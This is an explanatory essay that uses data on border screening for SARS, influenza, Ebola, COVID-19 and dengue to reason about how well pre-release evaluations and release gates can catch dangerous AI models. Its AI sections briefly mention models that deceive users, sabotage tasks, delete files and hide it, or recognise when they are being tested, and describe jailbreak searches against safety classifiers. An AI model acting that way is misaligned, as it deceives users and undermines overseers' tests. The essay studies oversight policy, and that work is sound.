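# What one-time entry screening teaches about gating AI deployment on pre-release evaluations

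## What is entry screening, and how is a pre-release test of an AI model like it?

Entry screening means checking travellers once, on arrival, for signs of an infectious disease. Exit screening does the same at departure. Governments have used one or both against SARS, pandemic influenza, Ebola and COVID-19, mostly at airports. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, do something similar before they offer a new model to the public. The company's own staff, and sometimes outside testers or a government agency, test the model, and the company uses the results in deciding whether to release it and on what terms.

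Entry screening and pre-release testing both rely on a single check, after which the traveller enters the country or the model goes into general use. Epidemiologists have counted the cases that border screening catches since at least the SARS outbreak of 2003. Nobody has comparable counts for AI models, which have been tested this way for only a few years. The border data are therefore worth using, with care, to consider how much risk a pre-release test can remove and whether someone also has to monitor the model after release.

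### At the border

A traveller coming off a flight fills in a questionnaire: which countries, any fever or cough, any contact with a sick person. A thermal camera or a hand-held thermometer gives a quick reading of skin temperature. Most people are on their way to passport control within a minute. Someone with a high reading or a worrying answer goes to a side room, where a nurse or doctor takes the temperature again, asks more questions and judges whether the symptoms and the itinerary fit the disease. Those who still look suspicious give a sample for a laboratory test and may wait for the result in isolation. (During COVID-19 many countries skipped the funnel and demanded a laboratory test from everyone.)

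Later steps can't recover the cases that earlier steps miss. Even an excellent laboratory test won't find an infected traveller who had no fever and answered "no" to every question, because that traveller is never tested. Suppose, with invented figures, that the questionnaire or the camera flags 60% of infected travellers, the doctor refers 90% of those, and the laboratory test detects 95% of the infections referred to it. Together the steps find 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 51%, of infected travellers. The weakest step limits the total most, and it is usually the cheap first one.

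How good that is depends on what the government wants. To keep a disease out, officers must catch nearly every case, since one missed infection may be enough to start an outbreak. But a screen that misses many cases can still delay an epidemic. If the number of infected arrivals doubles every week, stopping half of them postpones the local epidemic by about a week, which may help a hospital short of beds. Officers can also hand out a card that lists the symptoms and a telephone number. The card reaches infected people whom the screen missed, so its value hardly depends on how well the thermometers work.

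### The arithmetic of a rare condition

The sensitivity of any such test is the share of those with the condition that it flags, and its specificity is the share of those without the condition that it clears. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 travellers, 10 of them infected, go through a screen with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99.9%.

| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
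| Flagged | 5 | about 100 | about 105 |
| Cleared | 5 | about 99,890 | about 99,895 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The yield, meaning the number of true cases found per person screened, is 5 in 100,000. About 100 healthy people have a bad afternoon, and only one flagged traveller in 21 is infected. Before the screen, a traveller picked at random had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being infected. For a cleared traveller the chance is 5 in 99,895, or about 1 in 20,000. In general, if *p* is the share infected, the chance that a cleared person is infected is

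*p*(1 − sensitivity) ÷ [*p*(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity],

which for a rare disease and a specific test comes to little more than *p*(1 − sensitivity). An officer who told a cleared traveller "you are almost certainly not infected" would be right, and would have been just as right before the screen. Nearly all of the comfort comes from the rarity of the disease.

Specificity mainly affects the number of false alarms, while the chance that a cleared traveller is infected depends much more on sensitivity. Raising the specificity to 99.99% cuts the false alarms from 100 to 10 but leaves that chance at about 1 in 20,000. Raising the sensitivity to 90% instead lowers it to about 1 in 100,000.

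Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after screening. In the example, half of the infected travellers get through, so half of the harm remains if they are as dangerous as those who are stopped. They may be more dangerous, because somebody infected yesterday passes easily and has all of their infectious days still to come. Because such recent infections are easily missed, epidemiologists distinguish sensitivity from ascertainment, the share of all infected travellers screened whom the programme detects. A test can be very sensitive during its detectable window, the period in which it can find an infection, but the programme can still have poor ascertainment if many travellers arrive outside that window. The example avoids this complication by applying the 50% to all ten.

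### What developers test before release

A pre-release evaluation tests a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards before the developer makes it available outside the company. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the other two.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try hard to draw out its abilities, a process known as elicitation. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, concerns systems that could significantly help people with only basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Testers therefore look for the best performance they can get, since poor elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such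 as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated the models' abilities to be low.

Behaviour is what the model tends to do, whether or not anyone asks for it, such as deceiving a user or sabotaging the work it has been given. The evidence here is an argument built from several claims rather than a single measurement. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the section on misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The section also lists limitations, including that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, may be more prevalent than Anthropic believes.

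Testers also attack the safeguards around the model, including classifiers, which are smaller programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. The testers use jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past such protections. By October 2026, Anthropic had an automated system for finding jailbreaks and had compared its results with those from bug bounties, which pay outside participants for each weakness they find. The target was for the system to match or beat the participants' collective findings, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* counts the target as met for classifiers that guard against biological weapons. This comparison directly measures one search method against another, but it doesn't estimate how many jailbreaks both methods missed.

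When tests cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, its developer can rely instead on evidence that safeguards will prevent misuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 after tests of the models' abilities could not rule out that they would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

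### From a result to a decision

A pre-release evaluation affects a model's release only if someone acts on the result. A release gate is a rule that makes release, or its conditions, depend on that result. The developer can release the model, release it with safeguards, restrict it to selected users, or withhold it. Border officials have much the same choices with a traveller, from admitting them without conditions to holding them in isolation.

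All of these have happened to AI models, though the decisions have seldom followed a clear rule. In June 2026 OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of trusted partners, citing a request from the US government. On November 30, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. The reasons given were a government's request and a chief executive's judgement about pace, not a test score that crossed a threshold.

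### The developers' own gates

Developers still set most gates themselves. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and describe most risk management in the industry as voluntary. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as under Anthropic's policy, the company names abilities that would be dangerous, tests for them, and ties stronger safeguards to each.

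Anthropic's policy has changed the most visibly. The company published it in September 2023, and in versions before 2026 it promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, which meant pausing if it could not. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, which dropped this unilateral promise. The company cites a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen, so it dropped the commitment in anticipation.

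*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, anticipates anger from people who thought the old policy was binding, and points out that the company could always revise it and had always said it might. That point is fair but awkward for the defence, because it means the earlier gate was weaker than many readers supposed, and the present one is weaker still on paper. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI on balance preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

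Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. It separates what the company plans to do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic explicitly promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that could replace its research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic may still pause in other cases, as it did in November, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

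This gate has less exact criteria and looser timing than a barrier at the border. An airport can set its camera to sound an alarm at 38°C, but Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. When it concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, it called the assessment more subjective than it would like. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust need to approve it only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway. The timing is looser because Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on all its public models every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more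 capable than those it has already analysed in public.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) now requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it, although they still write the contents themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how the state implements the act will matter well beyond California.

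### The European code

The European Union comes closer to a pre-release gate with a regulator involved. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter commit to defining in advance what level of risk they will accept, evaluating the model against it, and proceeding only if they judge the risk acceptable. They also write a report on each model before placing it on the market and give the report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for these models. After release, they must continue to monitor and report.

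Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act also apply to providers who don't sign. The company tests its own model, compares the result with its own criterion and decides whether to release it. The AI Office does not issue permits, but it can then challenge the decision. The equivalent at an airport would be for each airline to screen its own passengers and send the health ministry its method and findings.

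### The American order and its unpublished framework

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps select. The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public launch. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

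This is like screening for one disease at a border where travellers may decline the check. The benchmark does not cover biological weapons or misaligned behaviour. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be narrow, and the review may be too short to identify the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models by it, and that nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) is more favourable. It argues that any workable mandatory regime would first need a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

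Outsiders cannot judge whether the benchmark can do that. The White House said on August 3 that it had finalised the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the text on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A first batch of 132 pages arrived within two weeks, with nearly everything of substance blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

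On October 30 the government refused outright to release records on its AI testing framework, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as a September agreement. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a summary of the refusal letter on a small news site, the government is withholding 60 pages, including a seven-page document of July 31, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Its stated grounds include national security and confidential commercial information. As of the latest accounts, from early November 2026, the administration has not published the framework. Without its threshold or results, outsiders cannot estimate the framework's sensitivity or specificity.

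There is also a dispute about whether "voluntary" is the right word. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 with restricted access, and it launched the model broadly only after the administration gave what the news site Axios called a green light. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to a licensing regime without a statute. The think tank politically opposes the administration and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but its description of the incentives is still hard to dismiss. A developer that has seen a competitor's product removed from the market will not treat the next request as optional, whatever section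 3(c) provides.

### Two ways to draw the comparison

In one version of the analogy, the model is the traveller. Testers examine each new model, and the gatekeeper lets it in or holds it. Sensitivity is then the share of dangerous models that the evaluation flags, and a false alarm is a harmless model that customers get late or never. The NSA's benchmark fits this version, since a model either is a covered frontier model or is not. So do the ability thresholds in the developers' frameworks. Sensitivity is harder to interpret for models than for travellers, because airports see millions of passengers, whereas the leading developers together release perhaps a few dozen important models a year, and nobody knows how many of those are dangerous. A sensitivity of 50% has a clear meaning for ten infected travellers in 100,000, but for a single model it is closer to a degree of belief that the evaluation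 would flag the model if it were dangerous.

In the other version, the model is more like the aircraft, and the travellers are everything it might do in response to requests. Most of these behaviours are harmless, but a few are harmful, such as giving instructions for a weapon when jailbroken, or deleting files and hiding the fact. Testers look for the harmful ones, and the developer repairs or blocks those they find and releases the model with whatever remains. Sensitivity is now the share of harmful behaviours that the testers find, and a false alarm occurs when, for example, a classifier blocks a student's innocent question about chemistry. Anthropic's contest between its automated system and the bug-bounty participants fits this version, because both sides looked for individual faults in a product that the company meant to keep running.

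What a pass means depends on whether the traveller is the whole model or each of its behaviours. If it is the whole model, a wrong pass puts a dangerous system into general use. If each behaviour is a separate traveller, the test will normally miss some harmful behaviours in every release, and the useful question is how many remain, how much harm each can do, and how often users will encounter them.

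## How many infected travellers has entry screening caught?

Entry screening has caught very few infected travellers in most outbreaks. *Exit and Entry Screening Practices for Infectious Diseases among Travelers* (Mouchtouri, Christoforidou and colleagues, 2019) has the fullest collection of counts. It reviews 27 articles on screening at airports, ports and land borders, most of them about airports. *Risk Assessment and Management of COVID-19 Among Travelers* (Dollard, Griffin and colleagues, 2020) gives the figures for US airports in the first year of COVID-19.

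The table lists the programmes with the most complete records. The last column is the hardest to fill because someone has to diagnose the missed patients later and find out where they had been. The Australian and New Zealand entries in that column follow from published sensitivities of 6.67% and 5.8%.

| Programme | Screened | Flagged | Confirmed | Missed (known or estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
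| SARS, Australia, 2003 | 1.84 million | 794 | 0 | unknown |
| SARS, Canada, 2003 | 677,494 | 2,478 | 0 | unknown |
| SARS, Singapore, 2003 | 442,973 | 136 | 0 | unknown |
| Influenza, Australia, 2009 | 625,147 | 5,845 | 3 | about 42 |
| Influenza, New Zealand, 2009 | 456,518 | 406 | 4 | about 65 |
| Influenza, Taiwan, 2009 | 1,732,455 | 2,685 | 12 | 47 |
| Ebola, exit from Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, 2014–16 | 300,000 | not given | 0 | 4 |
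| Ebola, UK, 2014–15 | 3,388 | 130 | 0 | 1 |
| COVID-19, US, 2020 | 766,044 | 298 | 9 | unknown (14 found by other routes) |
| Dengue, Taiwan, 2007–10 | 52,047,769 | 48,115 | 406 | 504 |

### SARS and pandemic influenza

None of the SARS programmes in the review found a confirmed case, although Australia, Canada, Singapore and Taiwan together screened nearly three million arrivals. Singapore kept screening until September 2003 and recorded 4,044 travellers with a temperature above 37.5°C. It sent 327 of them to hospital and admitted 39, none of whom had SARS.

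We can't tell from these zeros how many infected travellers the screens missed, or whether there were any to miss, because Mouchtouri and colleagues list the number of imported cases as unknown in all four places. The national totals for the epidemic (346 cases in Taiwan, 251 in Canada and 238 in Singapore) can't be used instead, because they include people who caught SARS locally. The Canadian screening counts also start only in mid-May.

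In 2009, pandemic influenza was common enough among travellers for entry screening to catch some cases. The yield ranged from 0.01 confirmed cases per 10,000 travellers in one Japanese programme to 2.2 in China, where officers found 132 cases among about 600,000 people. In a WHO (World Health Organization) survey of ten countries, the combined yield was 0.04 per 10,000. Yield depends as much on how many travellers are infected as on how well officers screen them, so the 200-fold difference between the two countries does not by itself show that one screened better.

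The share of infected travellers caught is more informative. It was about 6% in Australia and New Zealand and 20% in Taiwan. Japanese researchers looked at 151 people who had caught the virus while travelling abroad in May and June 2009. Border officers had found 10 of them and missed another 24 who had symptoms on arrival. The rest apparently had no symptoms yet, so even if officers had caught those 24, they would have found only 34 people, or about 23%.

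Most of these shares are probably too high, because the count omits infected people who never saw a doctor. Screening also raised many false alarms. Australian officers flagged nearly 2,000 travellers for each case they confirmed.

Screening that finds few cases might still delay local spread. One comparison of countries with and without entry screening, which Mouchtouri and colleagues cite, suggested that screening delayed the first reported local influenza cases by 7 to 12 days. But the countries that screened were also taking other measures, and the comparison could not separate their effects from those of screening.

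### Ebola in West Africa

During the 2014 to 2016 Ebola epidemic, WHO asked the affected countries to screen departing travellers. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone screened about 300,000 and found nobody with Ebola. Four infected people flew out during that time, none of them obviously ill when they travelled.

Wickramage (2019), in *Airport Entry and Exit Screening during the Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak*, examines the records of Freetown's airport in Sierra Leone. Staff screened 166,242 people, about half of them departing, and flagged ten, all of them departing. Five had malaria, two of them with typhoid as well, and were not allowed to board. The other five had mild respiratory infections. Staff found all ten with hand-held thermometers, and the fixed thermal cameras led to no referrals.

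A British and an Italian health worker passed the exit checks and developed Ebola after they got home. Wickramage traced their forms and found that both had declared that they worked with Ebola patients, but neither had a temperature or symptoms that justified stopping them under the rules. In both cases the questionnaire collected the important fact, and the failure was in the rules for acting on it.

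Screening on arrival found no infected travellers either. US officials screened 7,587 travellers between October 2014 and January 2015, referred 543 for further assessment of their exposure and sent 12 to hospital. Belgium screened 13,356 people and found no suspected cases. Mouchtouri and colleagues count nine imported cases in the US, but that figure probably includes patients flown home for treatment, who would not have gone through routine entry screening.

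### COVID-19 at US airports

The US programme began on January 17, 2020, with passengers from Wuhan at three airports. It expanded to cover 15 airports and arrivals from the rest of mainland China, Iran, much of Europe and Brazil. Staff used the usual temperature check and questionnaire. Of 766,044 travellers screened, 298 met the criteria for a public health assessment, 35 had a laboratory test and nine tested positive, or about one in 85,000.

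Nine is a minimum because medical officers assessed 278 people with symptoms but had only 35 of them tested. A quarter of those tests came back positive, so some of the other 243 people were presumably infected too, though a smaller share, since staff tended to test those who seemed most likely to be infected.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which ran the programme, learned of 14 more infected travellers from other sources, such as airline reports and pre-travel test results. Screening therefore caught nine of the 23 known cases, or 39%, but its true detection rate was almost certainly far lower, because the CDC could not match cases that states reported later to the travellers it had screened. The CDC ended the programme in September 2020, and Dollard and colleagues concluded that symptom screening was ineffective at finding cases.

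### The 2026 Ebola outbreak

A new outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) has since tested border screening again. The cause is Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola virus with no known vaccine or treatment. By October 20, 2026, the country had confirmed 9,704 cases, including 4,687 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). In an August update, WHO (2026) had already reported 20 cases in Uganda and one in France.

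Kenya's health minister announced that the country had screened over 140,000 travellers from affected regions without a confirmed case (Kipruto, *Duale*). By October 6 the total had passed 652,000 arrivals, and 267 suspected samples had been tested, according to a Radio France Internationale report (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026).

The checks were not always thorough. A June report from Capital FM (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026) described crowds at a single health checkpoint in Nairobi's airport, where overwhelmed staff reportedly let some passengers through without taking their full details. An aid worker who flew in from Kinshasa in September told Reuters the process took less than two minutes.

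The first Ebola patient found in Kenya had lived in the DRC for seven years and had fallen ill there about a month before he reached Nairobi. He travelled by road from Beni, in the north-eastern DRC, to the Ugandan capital, Kampala, across a border that Uganda had closed in May (Kannampilly, Okoth and Bonnerot, 2026, *Kenya Ebola case exposes gaps in border screenings*).

On October 3 he flew from Entebbe to Nairobi. Ugandan officials say his temperature was normal at Entebbe. Staff at Nairobi's airport checked him again and took a health declaration, and he passed. His relatives drove him straight to a hospital, where he had a fever, chills, muscle pain and bleeding beneath the skin. He died two days later.

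Kenyan officials immediately suggested that he might have taken medication to hide his symptoms. By October 22 Uganda's health ministry was stating as fact that he had taken paracetamol, according to Xinhua's *Uganda tightens Ebola screening after 2 patients transit* (2026). This explanation is plausible, though the ministry had an interest in it because its own checks at Entebbe had let him through. But paracetamol doesn't explain why the questionnaires didn't catch him. Travellers through Entebbe had to say whether they had recently been in the DRC, and several days after his flight officials were still trying to retrieve his answers.

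Eight of his contacts had also tested positive by October 20. CDC's *Ebola Outbreak* (2026) describes them as relatives or health workers, all already in quarantine when diagnosed. Border screening had missed the first case, leaving the hospital and contact tracers to contain it.

On October 20 Nigeria confirmed a case in its capital, Abuja, becoming the fifth country to detect the virus, according to WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Nigeria confirms imported case of Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease* (2026). Uganda's ministry says this patient, too, travelled from the DRC through Uganda, but without symptoms. WHO was still investigating the full travel history. If the ministry is right, temperature screening could not have detected the infection, and only an honest answer about travel or a rule against letting such a traveller board would have helped.

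Uganda responded by adding temperature scanners at Entebbe and planning special courts to prosecute travellers who hide symptoms. Kenya set up a separate gate for passengers from countries linked to the outbreak.

The US relied mainly on keeping exposed people off aircraft. It barred anyone who had recently been in the DRC, including US citizens, from commercial flights to the US. From November 3 it also required every air passenger to declare that they had not been in the DRC in the previous 21 days (WMAL, *U.S. Announces New Ebola Screening Requirement for International Air Travelers*, 2026). As of October 22 the CDC knew of no US cases from the Ebola outbreak. WHO advises against such travel restrictions.

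### What a count of zero can mean

India had screened 10,974 travellers by the end of July 2026 without finding a case, and until October Kenya had found none among a far larger number. Finding no cases can mean that none of the travellers were infected, or that officers missed those who were.

A hypothetical calculation shows how easily screening can miss every infected traveller. Suppose *k* infected travellers pass through and officers catch each one with probability *a*, independently of the others. The chance that they catch nobody is (1 − *a*)^*k*. For ten infected travellers, that chance is about 1 in 400 if *a* is 45%, roughly what Taiwan achieved with reported dengue cases. It rises to 54% if *a* is 6%, as for influenza in Australia and New Zealand.

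The formula doesn't include the number of healthy people screened, so finding no cases among 652,000 travellers is no better evidence than finding none among 10,974 that fewer than, say, ten infected people got in. It is, however, better evidence that infection is rare per traveller.

Information from outside the checkpoint helps reveal the cases that screening missed. For example, doctors can ask every new patient about recent travel, and somebody can compare the answers with the screening records. This is how the Japanese researchers worked out that officers had found 10 of 151 cases. The method works best for a disease that nearly always makes people ill enough to seek care.

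Exit screening in West Africa detected no Ebola cases, though four exported cases are known. Mouchtouri and colleagues argue that any others would probably have been discovered, because Ebola is severe and seldom passes without symptoms. If so, the screening found nothing both because almost no travellers were infected and because it missed all four who were.

Health officials can also estimate how many travellers are infected from the number who travel and the infection rate where they come from. Or they can give a laboratory test to a random sample of the people the screen has cleared. Sampling would have been practical for COVID-19 in 2020, but not for Ebola, because even a sample of thousands would probably contain no infected person.

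Another way to test screening is to send known cases through it. Freetown's airport tested its procedures in exercises with actors, but Wickramage doesn't report how many of the actors the staff caught. Such exercises can show whether staff follow the procedure when someone has the signs they are screening for, but not how many infected people have no signs.

None of this was available for SARS in 2003, so that year's counts of zero remain ambiguous. The United States' count of zero in 2026 is even weaker evidence about screening, because the travel ban was meant to stop exposed people from reaching the screening queue.

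An AI developer whose tests find no dangerous ability in a new model has the same difficulty. Running more tests, like screening more travellers, means little until someone has measured how often such tests find an ability that a model is known to have.

### Dengue and tuberculosis

Some programmes have done much better. Taiwan has screened all arriving passengers for fever since 2003 as a permanent measure against dengue, a mosquito-borne viral disease. The screening caught 40% of known imported dengue cases in 2007, 44% in 2008, 53% in 2009 and 42% in 2010. Between 2013 and 2016 the share was about 44%, and officers also found 29 of 48 imported cases of chikungunya, another mosquito-borne disease.

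Screening from 2007 to 2010 found only about 8 dengue cases per million travellers. China's influenza programme found about 220 cases per million, but nobody knows what share of infected travellers it caught. A low yield therefore doesn't prove that a screening programme is poor at detecting infections.

The Taiwanese percentages somewhat overstate the share of all infected travellers that screening caught. They are based only on imported cases that doctors or officials eventually recognised, and many dengue infections cause few symptoms or none. The 45% in one of the evaluations is explicitly a share of imported cases *with fever*.

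Better cameras are unlikely to be the main explanation. In most of the trials collected in *Review of the efficacy of infrared thermography for screening infectious diseases* (Khaksari, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), infrared devices flagged between 75% and 94% of people with a fever, though in one trial in Pakistan they flagged only 14%. A camera that detects most fevers will find many dengue patients if they arrive with a fever, but few people with influenza if most of them arrive without one.

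Unlike entry screening, tuberculosis screening for migrants takes place before travel. Applicants from countries where the disease is common have a chest X-ray, and those with suspicious results give sputum for laboratory tests, which can take weeks. The UK's programme has found on the order of 100 cases per 100,000 applicants, compared with about one per 100,000 travellers in the US COVID-19 programme.

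Even good screening misses some infected people. Aldridge and colleagues (2016, *The Lancet*) followed 519,955 migrants who were screened for tuberculosis before moving to England, Wales or Northern Ireland. Nearly 1,900 of them later fell ill with the disease, a rate of roughly 150 cases per 100,000 people per year. Many had probably carried a dormant infection, which an X-ray for active disease is not designed to find.

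Dengue often causes a high fever and tuberculosis often leaves a shadow on the lung, so there is often a sign for the examiner to find at the moment of the check. Both diseases also have a specific follow-up test, and for much of the dengue programme Taiwanese officers had a rapid one at the airport. Both programmes are permanent, so the staff get practice and the authorities can compare what they find with what doctors find later.

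Conditions for screening were much less favourable during SARS and COVID-19. Governments set up the checks in a hurry, fever and cough could have many other causes, and infected people could travel before they had any symptoms. SARS was also so rare among travellers that even a good screen might have found no cases.

Missing a case of dengue also usually does less harm than missing a case of SARS. Dengue normally spreads between people only through a suitable mosquito, so a screen that finds half of the cases removes a useful part of the risk. Each SARS case that such a screen missed could have started a chain of infections.

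### What the programmes cost and what else they did

None of the 27 articles in the 2019 review contains a systematic cost-effectiveness analysis, but a few include costs. Canada spent an estimated C$7.55 million on airport screening for SARS and found no cases. In New South Wales, staffing the airport clinics during the 2009 influenza pandemic cost about US$50,000 per case detected.

For COVID-19, the CDC transferred about $57 million to the Department of Homeland Security to support the screening, or more than $6 million for each of the nine cases. The $57 million excludes the CDC's own staff and equipment. At the peak, about 750 screeners worked at the airports.

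Evaluators disagree about even the dengue programme. One group called it cost-effective because finding a case at the airport cost about as much as finding one by other forms of surveillance. Another judged its cost-effectiveness low because of the false alarms. From 2007 to 2010, fewer than one in a hundred flagged travellers had dengue.

Governments have also wanted screening for reasons other than detection. Mouchtouri and colleagues list several that health officials report: it may discourage sick people from flying, it reassures the public, and it helps keep flights open for relief workers who would otherwise struggle to reach an epidemic. These benefits may be large, particularly the last, but they are hard to measure. For example, nobody has counted the people who stayed home because they expected to be screened.

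Health advice and contact details are easier to document. During the West African Ebola epidemic, US officials gave each traveller from the affected countries a thermometer, information about the disease and a prepaid phone for calling the local health department. Canada's contact form for SARS is thought to have cut the time needed to get a flight's passenger details from weeks to two days.

In the COVID-19 programme, staff who collected details by hand obtained both a phone number and an address for 98% of the records. After they stopped, electronic data from airlines and federal databases supplied both for only 22%.

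Even good records often went unused. The CDC passed on details to health departments for about 68% of the travellers it screened. Some records were too old or incomplete to send, and six states had declined to receive them because they had other priorities. By then, health departments were dealing with their own outbreaks and could not contact most of the people on the lists.

The Canadian evaluation of SARS screening recommended spending the money on screening and infection control where patients enter the health system, because travellers with a serious infection tend to go to hospitals and clinics. Kenya's first Ebola patient in 2026 went to one within hours of passing the airport checks.

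## Why does one test at the border miss so much of the risk?

One test misses much of the risk mainly because many infected people travel within days of catching a disease, before there is anything to detect. These travellers also have most of their infectious period ahead of them. Better equipment would catch some of the infected people airports miss, but often not those who were infected so recently.

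### Three reasons for a miss

An infected traveller can pass a screen because the infection is not detectable at that moment, because the test misses a detectable infection, or because the traveller hides it. Most undetectable infections are recent, though some people never develop the signs that officers look for.

Tests can be wrong even when trained staff use them. In 2009 quarantine officers had a rapid influenza kit that was only about 70% accurate, according to an article that Mouchtouri and colleagues reviewed. Travellers may also conceal illness or exposure. During the SARS outbreak, some hid their symptoms to get treatment in Taiwan, where it cost less than in Hong Kong. Evaluators of the Australian programme thought others might have denied contact with SARS patients or taken drugs to lower a fever, as Kenya's first Ebola patient reportedly did in 2026.

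It isn't always clear whether a traveler who passes screening was hiding symptoms. *Case Report of Clade Ib Monkeypox Virus Infection Linked to Travel* describes a man with mpox, a viral disease that causes a rash, who arrived in Thailand in 2024. He walked to the screening area voluntarily, wearing a hat and long sleeves, and reported no illness. The officer saw no rash on his face. The man may have been hiding his rash or may simply have dressed that way, but a closer examination might have found it either way.

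A more accurate thermometer reduces only the misses caused by errors in the test itself. A laboratory test on a nasal swab can detect a virus even when paracetamol has lowered the traveller's fever, and it can find some infections before symptoms start. But no swab test can detect an infection an hour after exposure or catch a traveller who avoids the checkpoint.

### Incubation and honest answers

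*Effectiveness of traveller screening for emerging pathogens is shaped by epidemiology* (Gostic, Kucharski and Lloyd-Smith, 2015) models screening for six viruses, including SARS, Ebola and two types of influenza. The simulated travellers go through a fever check and a questionnaire at departure, then both again on arrival after a 24-hour journey. In the model, scanners detect 70% of fevers, the average in a review of such devices. Travellers who know they were exposed admit it 25% of the time on each questionnaire. Those with no fever and no known exposure always pass.

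The model's inputs for Ebola give a rough estimate of how many infected travelers a single checkpoint can catch. About 87% of patients have a fever when they fall ill, and 86% know how they were exposed. Before symptoms start, only the questionnaire can work, and it catches about 22% (0.86 × 0.25). After symptoms start, the scanner catches about 61% (0.87 × 0.70), and the scanner and questionnaire together catch about 69%.

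If every traveller answered honestly, the questionnaire alone would catch 86% of people with Ebola even before they felt ill, when a perfect thermometer would catch none. Honesty would help less with the 2009 influenza, because only 29% of patients in one Chinese study knew they had been exposed. It would not help with MERS, a coronavirus disease, because nobody had established risk factors to ask about.

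The 25% figure for honest reporting is based on only seven detected cases. Gostic and colleagues used data from influenza screening in Australia and New Zealand, which found 3 of 45 and 4 of 69 infected travellers. They assumed that a quarter of the infected travellers knew of their exposure, the low end of the Chinese estimate. The share of those who reported it is then 3 ÷ (0.25 × 45), or 27%, in Australia and 4 ÷ (0.25 × 69), or 23%, in New Zealand. They call 25% an upper bound because if more travellers knew of their exposure, a smaller share of them reported it. The Australian officers also checked for fever, so honest answers may not account for all three of their cases.

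Incubation matters because it determines how many travellers have symptoms by the time they reach the airport. The average time from exposure to symptoms is about nine days for Ebola and between two and four for the 2009 influenza. A growing epidemic makes this worse, since most of the people infected at any moment caught the disease recently. Suppose that people travel until they are too ill to do so, *D* days after infection, and that each case infects *R*₀ others on average. The model then gives the share of infected travellers who caught the disease within the last *t* days as

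(1 − e^(−*R*₀*t*/*D*)) ÷ (1 − e^(−*R*₀)).

With *R*₀ = 2, about 73% of infected travellers are in the first half of that period, compared with 50% in a stable epidemic. An airport with the same staff and cameras will therefore catch a smaller share of cases while an epidemic is growing, which is when governments most want to keep the disease out.

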